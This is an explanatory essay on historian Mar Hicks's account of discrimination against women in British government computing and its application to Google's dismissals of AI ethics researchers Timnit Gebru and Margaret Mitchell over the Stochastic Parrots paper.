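# Mar Hicks on Google's dismissal of Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell

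## The dismissals at Google, 2020 to 2021

Mar Hicks is a historian of computing and an associate professor at the University of Virginia's School of Data Science. According to the university's *Mar Hicks* page, they study computing and labor, as well as technologies presented as revolutionary that hide "regressive ideals". Their first book is about how Britain lost its early lead in computing by discarding its women computer workers. Between December 2020 and February 2021, Google pushed out Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, the two women who led its Ethical AI team, which studied the social harms of AI systems. Many onlookers wondered whether one research paper could have caused all this, or whether the trouble was older and more general. Hicks wrote about the case in a 2024 essay.

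### The Ethical AI team

Mitchell came to Google from Microsoft in 2016 and formed the team late in 2017. Gebru, whose Stanford doctorate was in computer vision (software that interprets images), joined as co-lead in September 2018. The team had about a dozen members and was part of Google Brain, the company's most prominent AI laboratory. Google's other teams working on AI safeguards had closer ties to the business. *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* (Simonite, 2021), a long Wired article, gives the fullest chronology of the group and its end.

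The team's main job was research, but Mitchell also wanted to change products, and sometimes the team succeeded. Its members noticed that Smart Reply, the Gmail feature that suggests short answers, defaulted to "he" when a message mentioned an engineer. One of them raised this informally with an engineer on the project, and after more conversations Google removed gendered pronouns from the suggestions. In January 2019 Mitchell, Gebru and seven collaborators introduced Model Cards, which are like nutrition labels for models and list the conditions under which a model works well or badly. Google's cloud division adopted them. The team also helped persuade Google to offer only a narrow face-recognition service, which identified public figures for vetted media customers, while Microsoft and Amazon sold theirs for almost any use.

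Gebru was already well known for a study of commercial face analysis that press accounts often describe imprecisely. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) ran photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries through gender classifiers sold by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. The software labelled each face male or female but did not have to identify anyone. Error rates for darker-skinned women ranged from 20.8% to 34.7%, depending on the vendor, while the highest rate for lighter-skinned men was 0.8%. The study did not include Amazon's system. Raji and Buolamwini (2019) tested that system in *Actionable Auditing*, a follow-up that Gebru did not co-author, and found an error rate of 31.37% for darker-skinned women.

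Both women also criticized Google as an employer. In meetings with Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, Mitchell said that unfair performance reviews had kept her from getting raises and promotions, and Gebru said that a man with less experience had been hired at a more senior level. Google promoted Gebru, and Dean let Mitchell change supervisors. In 2019 Gebru, Mitchell and two colleagues circulated a document complaining that senior managers dismissed observations about inequality as "temper tantrums". Some colleagues found Gebru hard to deal with, and one Google researcher told Simonite that her behavior was "very far outside the norm". So by the autumn of 2020 managers had several possible grievances against these internal critics (employees whose job includes finding fault with their employer's technology), and it is hard to tell how much any single paper contributed to the dismissals.

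### The Stochastic Parrots paper

A large language model is an AI system trained on very large amounts of text to predict and produce language. By October 2019 Google was using one, BERT, in its search engine. In September 2020 Gebru and Mitchell learned that 40 Google employees had met to discuss the future of such models without inviting their team. That month Gebru asked Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, whether she had written anything on the ethics of the technology. Bender had not, so the two wrote a paper with Mitchell, three other members of the Google team and one of Bender's graduate students.

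In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) used earlier findings, not new experiments, to ask whether language models could be too big. They first considered the energy and money that training requires. They cited an estimate that training a single model, including an automated search for the best design, emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, while the average person accounts for about 5 tonnes a year. Ordinary training takes far less energy (for a basic version of BERT, about as much as a flight across the United States), but the gains could be tiny for the money spent. An extra 0.1 points on a standard measure of English-to-German translation quality cost about $150,000 in computing. They also objected that people in the Maldives, which rising seas may cover by 2100, suffer the climate effects of ever larger English models, while nobody builds models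 on that scale for their own language, Dhivehi.

Bender and colleagues also criticized the training data. Text scraped from the internet is vast but unrepresentative. The text behind GPT-2, a model from OpenAI, came from pages that Reddit users had linked to, and a 2016 survey found that 67% of American Reddit users were men and 64% were between 18 and 29. Filtering can make this worse. The builders of one large dataset removed pornography using a list of about 400 "bad words", which must also have removed pages written by and for LGBTQ people. Models trained on such text pick up its prejudices. Bender and colleagues used the term "documentation debt" for the problem that arises when the makers of a dataset do not document it as they build it and then cannot because it is too large. They recommended budgeting for documentation at the start and collecting no more text than the budget covers.

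The paper's title comes from its argument about meaning. A language model learns from text alone which words tend to occur together. The paper argues that it has no access to what the words mean and no intention to communicate. Readers supply the meaning out of habit, and so may trust text that no one is accountable for. The paper gives an example of a fluent error in machine translation. Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after software translated his Facebook post, "good morning" in Arabic, as "attack them" in Hebrew. Bender and colleagues were writing about the models of 2018 to early 2021. People also dispute whether the much stronger later systems understand language, but the paper's points about cost and data do not depend on the answer.

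An academic who read the submitted paper called it "middle of the road", and Mitchell expected people to find it boring.

### Gebru's exit, November and December 2020

Gebru had told Dean and Google's communications staff about the paper well in advance. On 19 November, a week before Thanksgiving, Megan Kacholia, a vice president of engineering at Google Research, called her into a video meeting at short notice. Kacholia gave her until 27 November to retract the paper or remove her name and those of her Google colleagues from it.

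Kacholia gave Gebru's manager, Samy Bengio, a confidential document containing the objections and told him to read it to her but not send it. Bengio read it to her on Thanksgiving Day. According to Gebru's recollection and her notes from the time, the document contained no specific edits. Its objections were that the paper painted too bleak a picture and that Google had engineered its own uses of language models to avoid the pitfalls. Gebru spent the holiday writing a six-page reply asking how she might revise the work. The following Monday, Kacholia wrote back asking her to confirm that she had withdrawn the paper or removed the names.

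Gebru sent two emails on Tuesday 1 December. In one, she told Kacholia she would take her name off the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and how, and set up a more transparent process for future research. Otherwise she would leave, after taking time to settle her team. She sent the other to Brain Women and Allies, an internal list. Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* contains the full text. Gebru told her colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity, saying that leaders faced "zero accountability". She wrote that about 14% of her organization's hires that year were women, compared with 39% of Bengio's, and that he had no incentive to hire more women. She described the order to retract as "silencing marginalized voices" and advised her readers to think about pressure from outside the company.

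Google answered the next day, 2 December. Gebru was on a road trip and found out when one of her staff messaged to ask whether she had resigned. She then found an email from Kacholia in her personal inbox. Kacholia refused the conditions, wrote that Gebru's employment should end "faster than your email reflects", and said parts of her message to the list were "inconsistent with the expectations of a Google manager".

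Gebru says that Google fired her, while Google maintains that it accepted her resignation. They barely disagree about the facts. Gebru had made a conditional offer to leave at a later date, and Google ended her employment immediately, adding a complaint about her conduct. This was closer to a dismissal than to accepting a resignation, though Gebru first raised the possibility of leaving.

Dean gave Google's reasons in an email to staff on 3 December, which Platformer also printed. He wrote that the team had shared the paper a day before its deadline, when the company required two weeks, and had submitted it without waiting for comments. He said reviewers then found that it "didn't meet our bar for publication", and that it ignored research on more efficient models and recent work on reducing bias. Gebru responded in an interview with MIT Technology Review on 14 December. She said that the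 paper had 128 citations and that she had sought comments from people likely to disagree with it. She did not consider review by an unnamed group of senior staff with the power to shut down research to be peer review.

The conference's own reviewers accepted the paper, which counts against Dean's criticism of its quality. His complaint about missing citations is harder to judge. The published version discusses smaller models and energy-saving research, but its notes include web pages consulted in January 2021, so it doesn't establish what the November draft left out. Even if Dean was right, missing citations are normally a reason to revise a paper, and Gebru had asked how to revise this one.

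Simonite found no clear answer to who decided to stop the paper, or why. One employee who knew the review process said resistance grew as research came closer to search and advertising. Others suspected a turf fight with the responsible-AI teams that worked closer to the products. Google explained its secrecy by saying that managers feared Gebru would spread their comments around the company.

Gebru's exit came just after the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that enforces labor law, accused Google of illegally dismissing workers who helped organize protests. Many people remarked on the coincidence, as Kahn (2020) reported in *Google ethics researcher’s departure renews worries the company is silencing whistleblowers*. A petition calling on Google to explain how it had reviewed the paper and to commit itself to academic freedom had about 1,400 signatures by 4 December, according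 to Kahn (2020) in *Backlash against Google grows over firing of prominent Black A.I. researcher*. By 15 December, more than 2,600 Google employees and 4,300 other people had signed it, MIT Technology Review reported.

The paper came out in March 2021 under four names. According to its acknowledgments, it had seven authors, some of whom were required by their employer to remove their names. Mitchell appears as "Shmargaret Shmitchell", with the affiliation "The Aether". (Gebru had titled her six-page reply "Addressing Feedback from the Ether at Google".) Bender (2021) named the three unlisted authors, Vinodkumar Prabhakaran, Mark Díaz and Ben Hutchinson, in *On the dangers of stochastic parrots*, the slides of a later talk.

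### Mitchell's dismissal, January and February 2021

Mitchell stayed at Google and publicly defended Gebru, blaming her dismissal on racism and sexism at the company. Simonite's sources inside Google said that Mitchell also wrote a script to retrieve notes from her company email about incidents she considered discriminatory. Kahn (2021), in *Google fires another co-lead of its A.I. ethics research group*, wrote that she was searching for examples of discrimination against Gebru.

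In January 2021 Google's security system locked Mitchell out of the corporate network. In a statement quoted by Kahn (2021), in *Google takes action against another outspoken A.I. ethics researcher*, the company said that an account had "exfiltrated thousands of files and shared them with multiple external ...". Mitchell belonged to the Alphabet Workers Union, which workers at Google and its parent company had announced that month. The union said it was concerned about retaliation. On 19 February Google dismissed her for breaking its code of conduct and security policies, saying that she had removed confidential business documents and other employees' private data. Her lawyers said that Google had fired her after she raised concerns about race and gender equity.

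Mitchell said that she had run an automated search, so Google could cite a rule more easily in her case than in Gebru's. It is less clear whether the search took only notes on discriminatory incidents or thousands of files containing other people's data, a claim that rests on Google's own investigation. Even a real breach would not rule out retaliation, since an employer can have valid grounds for dismissing someone it already wanted to remove.

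### The review and the reorganization

Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, had promised in early December to look into Gebru's exit. About two weeks after she left, the remaining members of the team sent him demands that included an apology, Gebru's reinstatement and the reassignment of Kacholia.

Google responded on two successive days in February. On the 18th it put its responsible-AI teams, including the Ethical AI team, under Marian Croak, a vice president of engineering and one of its most senior Black executives. Croak would report to Dean. Kacholia would no longer oversee the researchers, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Fortune. Of the demands made of Google, this was the one it came closest to meeting. Croak already knew something of the quarrel, because Gebru had mentioned the paper to her in the autumn and Croak had asked for a copy. In a video announcing her appointment,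 Croak spoke of "dissension" in the field and said she hoped for conversation "in a more diplomatic way".

On the 19th, the day of Mitchell's dismissal, Google told staff that the review of Gebru's exit was over. It did not publish an account of who had made which decisions. Dean said he was sorry that the company had not handled Gebru's exit "with more sensitivity", but the decision stood. Google would now factor progress on diversity into its top executives' performance reviews, which partly addressed Gebru's complaint about accountability.

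Dean also promised researchers firmer guidance on "research goals and priorities". A Google source later told Simonite that work on sensitive or commercial topics would need more input from lawyers and product teams. Some researchers thought they had already seen an example of this. Nicholas Carlini, a Google researcher, had complained in a long internal email about changes that company lawyers made, after Gebru's exit, to another paper on language models. According to the email, the changes played down the problems the paper reported and removed references to Google's technology. Bengio, the manager to whom both women had reported, left for Apple.

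## The history Hicks draws on: women in British computing

Before writing about Google, Hicks studied computing in the British Civil Service. *Programmed Inequality* (2017) grew out of their doctoral dissertation and follows government computing from the Second World War to the late 1970s. Hicks argues that women did much of Britain's early computing work while the government graded and paid them as unskilled. In the 1960s, when managers saw how much power computers could give them, they replaced the women with men who often knew less. According to Hicks, the resulting shortage of skilled staff helped destroy the British computer industry. The personnel files strongly support Hicks's account of how the government treated these women, but the claim about the industry is more contested.

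### Low grades for skilled work

"Computer" was a job title before it meant a machine, and most people with that job were young women. During the Second World War, women operated Colossus, the code-breaking computer at Bletchley Park. Afterwards, women in government offices ran punched-card machines, which sorted and totalled data stored as holes in cards, and then the electronic computers that replaced them. Managers saw this work as little better than factory work.

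Hicks (2009) recounts in the dissertation *Compiling Inequalities* that officials looked into which recruits made good machine operators in 1945 and found that the best were young women from the academic grammar schools. This seemed to "disprove the theory that machine operating is inferior work". Three years later the government nevertheless created a separate Machine Operator Class, with poor pay and few chances of promotion, and gave the jobs to women. Senior operators could in principle rise into clerical or executive work, but such promotions were "virtually theoretical". Gilbey (2017), reviewing *Programmed Inequality* for Times Higher Education, notes that in 1953 male senior machine operators earned £460 to £570 a year and women £385 to £460, so the highest pay for women was the lowest for men.

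The government agreed to equal pay in 1954, after a decades-long union campaign, and phased it in over several years. It applied only where men and women held the same job title, which excluded women in all-female grades. A royal commission had estimated in the 1940s that a rule like this would leave out 54% of women in the Civil Service. Machine operators were the largest group left out, and people began to call their grades the "excluded grades". The Treasury argued that so few men did the work that the women's wage had become the market rate. This was circular, since the wage was low because women did the work. Higher pay scales for men in the same jobs still existed on paper, and unions based wage claims on them. The Treasury answered in a 1960 memorandum that a man in an excluded grade should get no more than the woman's rate.

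Private firms also relied on cheap female labor. Hicks's 2019 New Statesman article *Women's work* notes that IBM's British arm measured the manufacture of its computers in "girl hours", which cost less than "man hours". In the Civil Service, an employee who came out as a trans man in the late 1950s got an immediate raise because his employer now counted him as a man. Around the same time, managers advised a trans woman to hide or delay her transition so that her pay would not fall. Hicks tells both stories in *Sexism Is a Feature, Not a Bug*, a chapter in the 2021 collection *Your Computer Is on Fire*.

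### The woman who trained her replacements

The central government installed its first electronic computers for administrative work in 1958. Ten years later it had about a hundred, and nearly as many more for science. Hicks argues that the work changed much less than managers' opinion of it. Ministers had come to see computers as a means of controlling staff and the flow of work, and wanted future managers to run the machines. By custom, and sometimes by rule, women did not manage men. By 1962 the policy was to recruit most programmers from the Executive Class, a middle-management group that was only about 8% women.

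Officials did argue, on practical grounds, that more complex machines needed more capable staff. But they did not demand much technical knowledge from the new recruits. A Treasury specialist explained in 1962 that most clerical programming required only "a reasonable level of intelligence and certain aptitudes".

The best example is from 1959, at the Combined Tabulating Installation, a central office that processed government payrolls. A woman whom Hicks does not name, a senior machine operator, did the programming. With a new electronic computer arriving, the directors decided that executive officers should program instead, but none of those available knew how. In minutes that Hicks quotes, the directors described one man as "new and inexperienced" and planned to count him as a trainee for six months. A second man would also need long training. Meanwhile the woman, who had "a good brain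 and a special flair for this type of work", would do the programming and help to train her successor. She would receive a bonus, but her post would stay in its old grade. After about nine months an executive officer would take over and she would become his assistant.

The formal staffing report gave another reason for the change, which was that none of the office's machine operators was of high enough "caliber" to program, although one of them was already doing so. The report also rejected recruiting better-educated young women, on the grounds that they would be bored by the card punching that new women had to do and new men did not. Hicks (2017) writes in *A Feature, Not a Bug* that the supervisors of the operator who was already programming also wrote to each other about when she might leave to get married.

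The minutes describe a plan, and Hicks reports in later essays that it went ahead and that two men the woman had trained became managers above her. The files don't show how many other women this happened to, but the policy of preferring executive officers covered the whole Civil Service.

### The shortage

The policy worked badly because the men it favored did not want the jobs. Many thought computing was a "backwater" that would slow their careers, and machine work still had a working-class image. When a call for programming trainees failed in the mid-1960s, the government repeated it with a promise that anyone who proved unsuitable could have their old job back. It also lowered the minimum age for promotion to the Executive Class from 28 to 25. Later, the department in charge of staffing suggested ignoring aptitude test results because the tests excluded too many people.

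Those who did train often left. In 1970 junior programmers and systems analysts, most of them men, resigned at a rate of nearly 40%. In one department every executive trainee reportedly quit straight after a superficial course in a programming language.

For a few years in the mid-1960s, the shortage was bad enough that some women got the higher technical posts. Only women from the white-collar office grades were eligible, and the government went back to its earlier hiring practices once the crisis eased in 1967. This is good evidence for Hicks's argument, because a shortage would not have made women employable if they had lacked the ability.

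Stephanie Shirley's career shows how much talent was available. She left government computing after men on her promotion board resigned rather than consider promoting a woman. In 1962 she founded Freelance Programmers, which employed mostly women working from home and always had more applicants than jobs. She signed her letters "Steve" because clients ignored letters signed "Stephanie". The government and large companies hired her firm for important work, including the software for Concorde's flight recorder.

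Sexism was not the only reason for the shortage. Hicks's dissertation also mentions a government pay freeze, which left salaries below those in industry, and many of the men who resigned went to better-paid jobs there. The government lost the skills of both these men and the women whom nobody would employ or promote, but the men's skills were not necessarily lost to the country.

### From the shortage to ICL

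Hicks argues that the government responded to its shortage of suitable men by trying to concentrate its computing on a few very large mainframes, which would need fewer people to run. In 1968 it pushed the remaining viable British manufacturers to merge into International Computers Limited (ICL). It funded ICL's research and promised to buy its computers, in return for a large say in what the company made. ICL neglected its smaller mainframes, which sold better, to develop the huge machines the government wanted. By the time it delivered them in the mid-1970s, as the 2900 series, customers preferred smaller, less centralized systems, and even the government had lost interest. ICL was by then most of the British computer industry, so the industry failed with it.

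This account is weakest on the reasons for the merger. Hicks describes a strike by the women who punched data for the new value added tax, to show how dependent the state had become on its computer workers, and then turns to the plan for the merger. But Britain introduced that tax only in 1973, so the strike cannot have influenced a decision made by 1968. Hicks's own work also suggests other motives. The government wanted British machines in its offices for national security, and hoped that exporting computers to former colonies would preserve some of its influence there. In 1970 an official at the Ministry of Technology described Britain as the only country besides the United States with a computer industry that could become world-class. A government with these ambitions might well have merged its manufacturers to compete with IBM even with plenty of programmers.

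The dissertation was more cautious than some of the later writing. Its abstract lists American competition, a failure to create a world market for British machines and a misjudgment of what the public sector needed, and adds labor problems as a "critical, and unrecognized, stumbling block." The abstract of Hicks's 2018 article for engineers, *When Winning Is Losing*, attributes the loss of Britain's lead solely to its discarding of trained women, which fits the evidence less well.

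Academic reviewers have mostly accepted the whole argument. Miltner (2019), in *Girls Who Coded*, calls it "original and convincing" and agrees that the pursuit of central control ruined ICL. Finn's review of *Programmed Inequality* likewise attributes the damage to the industry to the government's treatment of women. Boeva (2019), in a review for *Scientia Canadensis*, gives some weight to Britain's slow response to technical developments abroad. None of the three compares the argument with a rival account of ICL's decline. Hicks writes that the industry was nearly extinct by 1974, while Miltner places the collapse in the 1980s. A slower decline would leave more room for other causes.

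People closer to the industry have been more doubtful. On its page about *Programmed Inequality*, the LEO Computers Society praises the research but calls the hypothesis in the title "at best dubious", without explaining why. Paul McLellan, who blogs for the chip-design software company Cadence, argues in *Why the Nation That Invented the Computer Lost Its Lead* (2019) that Britain never had much of a lead. Colossus was a specialized code-breaking machine, and after the war the government destroyed the computers and swore everyone who had worked on them to secrecy. The Americans held seminars about their ENIAC computer, and from 1962 a defense agency paid for the first doctoral programs in computer science.

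This may explain why American research started faster. It is a weaker explanation of what went wrong later, because Britain recovered quickly from the secrecy. In 1951 the catering company Lyons built the LEO, the first electronic computer dedicated to business, and Hicks considers Britain the world leader in administrative computing in the early 1950s. So both explanations could be partly right, for different decades. Hicks has established that the government made its own computing projects slower and more expensive by refusing to promote people it had already trained. It remains uncertain how much this contributed to the fall of ICL.

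### Discrimination as a feature

In the 2021 chapter, Hicks concludes from this history that sexism in computing was what programmers call a feature (an intended function) rather than a bug (an unintended fault). Those who commissioned the systems wanted to keep control with the people who already had it, so they deliberately kept women out of jobs that carried authority, even though the policy backfired.

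Hicks calls meritocracy, the idea that ability decides who rises, a fiction that hides this discrimination. The Civil Service described itself as "a fair field with no favor" and used exams to recruit and promote. But women sat different exams for different jobs, and the government barred women in the old machine grades from applying for the new management-level computing posts. People could then cite the absence of women at the top as proof that they lacked talent or interest. After a talk Hicks gave at Google in 2017, a woman engineer asked whether women had simply liked computing less than men did. Shirley's surplus of applicants suggests they had not. Another answer comes from India, where companies that set up British computers for themselves sometimes gave the "feminized" job of card punching to all-male staffs.

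If Hicks is right, training more women will not be enough, because Britain already had trained women and got rid of them. The chapter concludes that such failures will continue "without significant outside intervention".

The evidence for intent is strong about jobs, because officials wrote down whom they did and did not want. It is weaker for the broader claim that computing exists to concentrate power, which would need evidence from many more places. Meritocracy was also useful to the women. Hicks points out in their dissertation that equal-pay campaigners got further in the Civil Service than they could have in private industry, because they could hold the government to the standard it professed.

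### What one country can show

Hicks first considered comparing Britain with the United States, but told Gilbey that they found so much unexpected material in the British archives that they focused on Britain instead. The comparison matters because American employers also kept women out of the better computing jobs, yet the American industry came to dominate the world. Hicks attributes this to the United States having a larger workforce and more money after the war. That is plausible, but it means that discrimination alone is not enough to ruin an industry, since a country with enough people and capital can waste talent for decades and still succeed.

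Hicks's British case shows in unusual detail how the process worked. Other research suggests that part of it was common to Britain and the United States. Miltner reviews Hicks's book alongside histories by Janet Abbate and Nathan Ensmenger, which describe American women losing ground as programming gained status. The British state controlled much of the country's computing and could hold women back with national grades and pay scales, whereas American companies relied on supposed signs of skill, such as a college degree, mathematical training or an aptitude test score. Private companies also have no obligation to put their personnel files in a national archive, so historians can seldom check their stated reasons against their internal minutes.

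## How Hicks reads the dismissals

Hicks first applied the British history to Google in August 2017, more than three years before Gebru's exit. James Damore, an engineer at the company, had written an internal memo that partly attributed the shortage of women in technology to biological differences, including a greater tendency to "neuroticism". The memo went viral and Google fired him. Hicks replied in the Washington Post on 9 August and the next day in The Conversation, a site for articles by academics.

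### The replies to the Google memo

The Post op-ed, which Gulf News reprinted, described how British women ran the early computers and then trained the men who replaced them. Hicks concluded from this that when women do the same jobs as men, employers "always find ways to undercut their expertise", by paying them less, promoting them more slowly or firing them. Hicks added that the same happens to people of color. Hicks saw the memo as one more attempt to play down women's contributions when women seemed to be gaining too much power.

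One country's files are good evidence against the memo, though they cannot support the word "always". The staffing of British computer rooms changed between the 1950s and the 1970s but biology did not, so innate differences cannot explain why the women disappeared. Hicks wrote in *The History of Computing is More Relevant Than Ever*, a blog post about the op-ed, that their disappearance had "everything to do with structural discrimination". British history is weaker evidence on whether average differences in interest or temperament matter today. That is a question for psychologists, and the op-ed did not discuss their research.

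The second article, *What the Google gender ‘manifesto’ really says about Silicon Valley* (Hicks, 2017), was more about Google itself. In it, Hicks described giving an unpaid talk at Google UK that summer on how technology companies undervalue women. A woman engineer in the audience asked whether biology made women less likely to be good engineers. She believed she had less emotional intelligence and more "intellectual intelligence" than most women, and wondered if most of them were doomed to fail. The 2021 chapter gives her question differently. Hicks took the question as a sign of how structural discrimination works: people hear a low opinion of their group so often that they come to share it.

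Hicks also blamed the company for the climate in which an engineer felt comfortable sending such a memo. In the week of the talk, Google had refused to give the US government data comparing women's and men's pay, saying that compiling it might cost $100,000. Hicks asked whether it was any surprise that some employees of such a company thought less of women. The refusal did not prove that Google underpaid women, and Hicks described the disparities only as alleged. Hicks called the firing of the memo's author "an expected move" after the bad publicity.

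### A sentence about the firings

Hicks's published comment on Gebru and Mitchell is brief. In March 2021, a month after Mitchell's dismissal, Hicks was the guest on "How Britain Killed its Computing Industry", an episode of the technology podcast *Tech Won't Save Us*. The episode notes link to coverage of both dismissals and of April Christina Curley, a diversity recruiter whom Google fired in September 2020. This suggests that the subject came up, though the notes are in the show's words. In the chapter published that year, Hicks remarked of the technology industry as a whole that when women speak out "they tend to lose their jobs".

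The confirmed comment on the case appears in *Watching the Generative AI Hype Bubble Deflate*, a 2024 essay that Hicks wrote with David Gray Widder, who also studies technology, for a Harvard series on the political economy of AI. The essay argues that the excitement over AI will do lasting damage even if it fades. In a paragraph on the climate, Widder and Hicks wrote that Google had seen its emissions rise "after firing employees for raising concern about generative AI's environmental costs". Google had also stopped claiming to be carbon neutral and had put back its target date for net-zero emissions. The sentence about the firings names no employees, but its footnotes cite Simonite's article on Gebru's ouster and a podcast that Emily Bender, Gebru's co-author, hosts with the sociologist Alex Hanna.

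This description of the case is partly right. The Stochastic Parrots paper began with energy use, and Dean's complaint that it ignored research on more efficient models was about that part. But the paper also objected to biased training data and to readers' misplaced trust in fluent text. Schwab (2021), in *Timnit Gebru’s ouster shows how Big Tech dominates AI ethics*, mentioned its points about bias before its points about carbon. Nothing made public about the internal review shows that Google acted because of the environmental argument in particular. Gebru emphasized a different issue, saying that Google fired her after she raised questions about its treatment of Black employees, in the middle of the dispute over the paper (Fortune, 2021).

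The word "firing" is also in dispute, since Google insists Gebru resigned. The sentence fits Mitchell least well, because neither explanation for her dismissal involves the environment. Google cited a breach of its security rules, and her lawyers cited her complaints about race and gender.

"Generative AI" is also a later label. The paper was about large language models in general, and Schwab noted that such models were involved in almost every English query on Google. The company therefore had an established product to protect in 2020, which makes a commercial motive more plausible than it might seem to a reader who associates "generative AI" with later chatbots.

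Hicks is a historian known for studying discrimination, so it is odd that the essay brings up the case without mentioning sex or race. The most likely explanation is that the paragraph was about emissions and Hicks wrote the essay with a co-author. Half a sentence on carbon is too little to treat as Hicks's full account of why Google removed the two women.

### Criticism before a technology settles

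In the same essay, Widder and Hicks argue that companies call a new technology inevitable in order to make it so, an argument more relevant to the dismissals than their sentence about them. Customers reorganize their work around the technology before it works well, then find it hard to go back. IBM used to redesign the offices where it installed its computers to suit the machines. Widder and Hicks say that AI companies now ask for the same kind of adaptation, and that even a poor technology can survive if enough other things depend on it.

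If this is right, criticism does the most good early, while people can still change or reject the design. Widder and Hicks had users and outside critics in mind, but this applies at least as well to internal critics, who can object before customers have seen a product. Gebru and her co-authors wrote their paper in autumn 2020, two years before ChatGPT made language models familiar to the public. Most businesses and schools had not yet reorganized around them.

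The dismissals did not stop the criticism. The paper was published anyway, and thousands of people signed a petition about it, though one of its authors had expected it to be boring. Google probably lost more in internal influence over its products than it gained in reduced public criticism.

Hicks returned to the subject in a UVA School of Data Science Q&A about a conference on "rethinking the inevitability of AI" that Hicks had organized with the historian Erik Linstrum. Hicks recalled that in 2023 companies, school districts and university administrators all told people to start using generative AI at once. Hicks felt this had "skipped over critical conversations" about whether to adopt it, at a time when technology companies were missing or abandoning their climate goals.

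One of the papers Hicks praised there was Zachary Loeb's on the Y2K problem, the fear that computers that stored years as two digits would fail in 2000. Loeb attributes how little went wrong to the large numbers of programmers who had spent the late 1990s fixing the software, though many people remember the problem as a false alarm. Hicks said that historians find it frustrating to hear that such things work out in the end, because they "won't unless we've fixed them". Much of the Ethical AI team's work could be misunderstood in the same way. When the team got Google to remove gendered pronouns from Gmail's suggested replies, the benefit was that users never had to complain about them, which a manager judging the team's value could easily have overlooked.

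In August 2025 Fast Company published another interview with Hicks, *Historian Mar Hicks on why nothing about AI is inevitable*. By then the industry's growth, which continued into 2026, was contradicting the 2024 essay's claim that the AI bubble was slowly deflating. The argument about inevitability does not depend on a collapse, but it has a different limitation. The essay's examples of technologies that were not inevitable include railroads, cars and electricity, all of which spread almost everywhere. The fact that people had a choice about them does not show which choice would have been better, or how much a few dissenting engineers could have changed.

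### From the machine grades to Google Research

Hicks's writings supply most of an argument that Google treated Gebru and Mitchell as the Civil Service had treated its women programmers. The last two steps are inferences from Hicks's work:

1. British managers relied on women's technical skill while computing had low status, and discounted it once computing brought power. (Hicks, from the government's files.)
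2. This was a common pattern in Western countries, and women and people of color in technology still meet it. (Hicks, in the op-ed and the 2021 chapter.)
3. Google lives on advertising, and companies like it have little incentive to resist sexism and racism and a profit motive to ignore them. (Hicks, in the chapter.)
4. Google made use of Gebru's and Mitchell's expertise until it threatened a valuable technology or the authority of the people in charge. (Inferred.)
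5. The dismissals were therefore a new case of the old pattern, and more than a quarrel over one paper. (Inferred.)

The fourth step has considerable merit. Google adopted the team's Model Cards, followed its advice on face recognition and promoted Gebru. Then she and Mitchell turned to language models, which MIT Technology Review (2020) called a line of research "core to Google's business", and managers ordered them to withdraw a paper that the conference's reviewers accepted. Likewise, in the government payroll office in 1959, a formal report found that no machine operator was capable of programming, even though one of them was doing it at the time. In each case the people in charge cited their low opinion of the work as their reason, but others who knew the work well thought better of it.

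Gebru and Mitchell say they had also complained of slow promotion and poor pay before Google dismissed them. Hicks had listed both in 2017 as ways of undercutting women.

The women differed greatly in rank, though. Written rules kept the machine operators in low grades whatever they did, and the woman in the payroll office lost her position while doing what her managers asked, including training her successor. Gebru and Mitchell led a team and could argue with the head of Google's AI research. They lost their jobs after openly challenging their managers in disputes. Google also employed them as critics. "Of course we are going to be writing about problems in AI," Gebru said, as Fortune (2020) reported.

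Stephanie Shirley, the programmer who left the Civil Service and founded her own firm, is a closer match. She had ability and some standing, and Hicks quotes her recollection that the more people recognized her as a serious woman with high ambitions, "the more violently I was resented". But Shirley chose to leave, and her quarrel was about her own promotion, not about whether her employer should build something.

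Google's choice of a successor is harder to fit into the pattern. The British directors wanted men in the new posts and said so. Google put its responsible-AI teams under Marian Croak, a Black woman and an experienced engineer, which is strange if it aimed to keep women or Black people out of authority. Croak's call for a more "diplomatic" conversation suggests that the company objected to confrontation. Sex and race could still have mattered, because managers may tolerate bluntness from a white man that they would punish in a Black woman. Testing this would require comparing Gebru's treatment with that of equally blunt men at Google. MIT Technology Review described her as one of the only Black women in the research division, so there are hardly any cases to compare.

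Damore's firing suggests a rival explanation, that Google gets rid of employees who embarrass it, whatever their politics. Hicks's own remark about bad publicity suggests the same. This explains Gebru's case less well, because the public had not heard of her paper when Kacholia told her to withdraw it, and most of the embarrassment came after Google forced her out. A simple commercial motive explains her case better. Google's lawyers later altered Nicholas Carlini's paper on language models, so men also faced interference when they wrote about this technology.

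Hicks's warning about national decline is the part of the history that applies least to the dismissals. In the chapter, Hicks compares the United States to Britain as a "fading empire" and says that discrimination has begun to hurt Silicon Valley. Britain's shortage came from holding back a whole class of workers, and two dismissals cannot cause a similar one, even if they discourage other people from joining.

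A narrower comparison is still fairly convincing. In both places, managers used people's expertise while keeping the power to decide when that expertise counted. Whether Google used that power against Gebru and Mitchell because they were women, or because Gebru was Black, is a question about motive. Hicks could answer that question for the Civil Service because officials recorded their preferences and the files were archived. For Google, the most useful documents would be the confidential objections that Bengio read aloud to Gebru, and the reviews of papers in which other employees criticized the same technology.

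## Can companies police their own AI? The evidence to December 2026

Google has not published the confidential objections to the Stochastic Parrots paper, so outsiders cannot judge whether they were sound. Opponents of self-policing, where a company's own staff and rules decide whether its AI is safe or fair enough to release, see this as a typical problem.

### The argument against self-policing

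The company pays its internal critics, decides what they may publish and can dismiss them, and it profits from the technology they criticize. This arrangement can fail even if everyone acts in good faith. A manager whose career depends on a product will notice the faults of a pessimistic paper about it more readily than the merits. Critics know this, and some will choose safer topics before anyone rejects their work. Most of the damage would then go unrecorded, which makes the argument hard for outsiders to test.

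A writer for The New Republic objected in December 2020 that Google was "the arbiter of what can be published or said in public" by its own experts about technology it profited from. Mar Hicks made a similar argument in a 2021 chapter, concluding that the industry will not fix itself without outside intervention. Hicks was writing about discrimination, however, so applying that conclusion to the safety of AI systems is the reader's inference.

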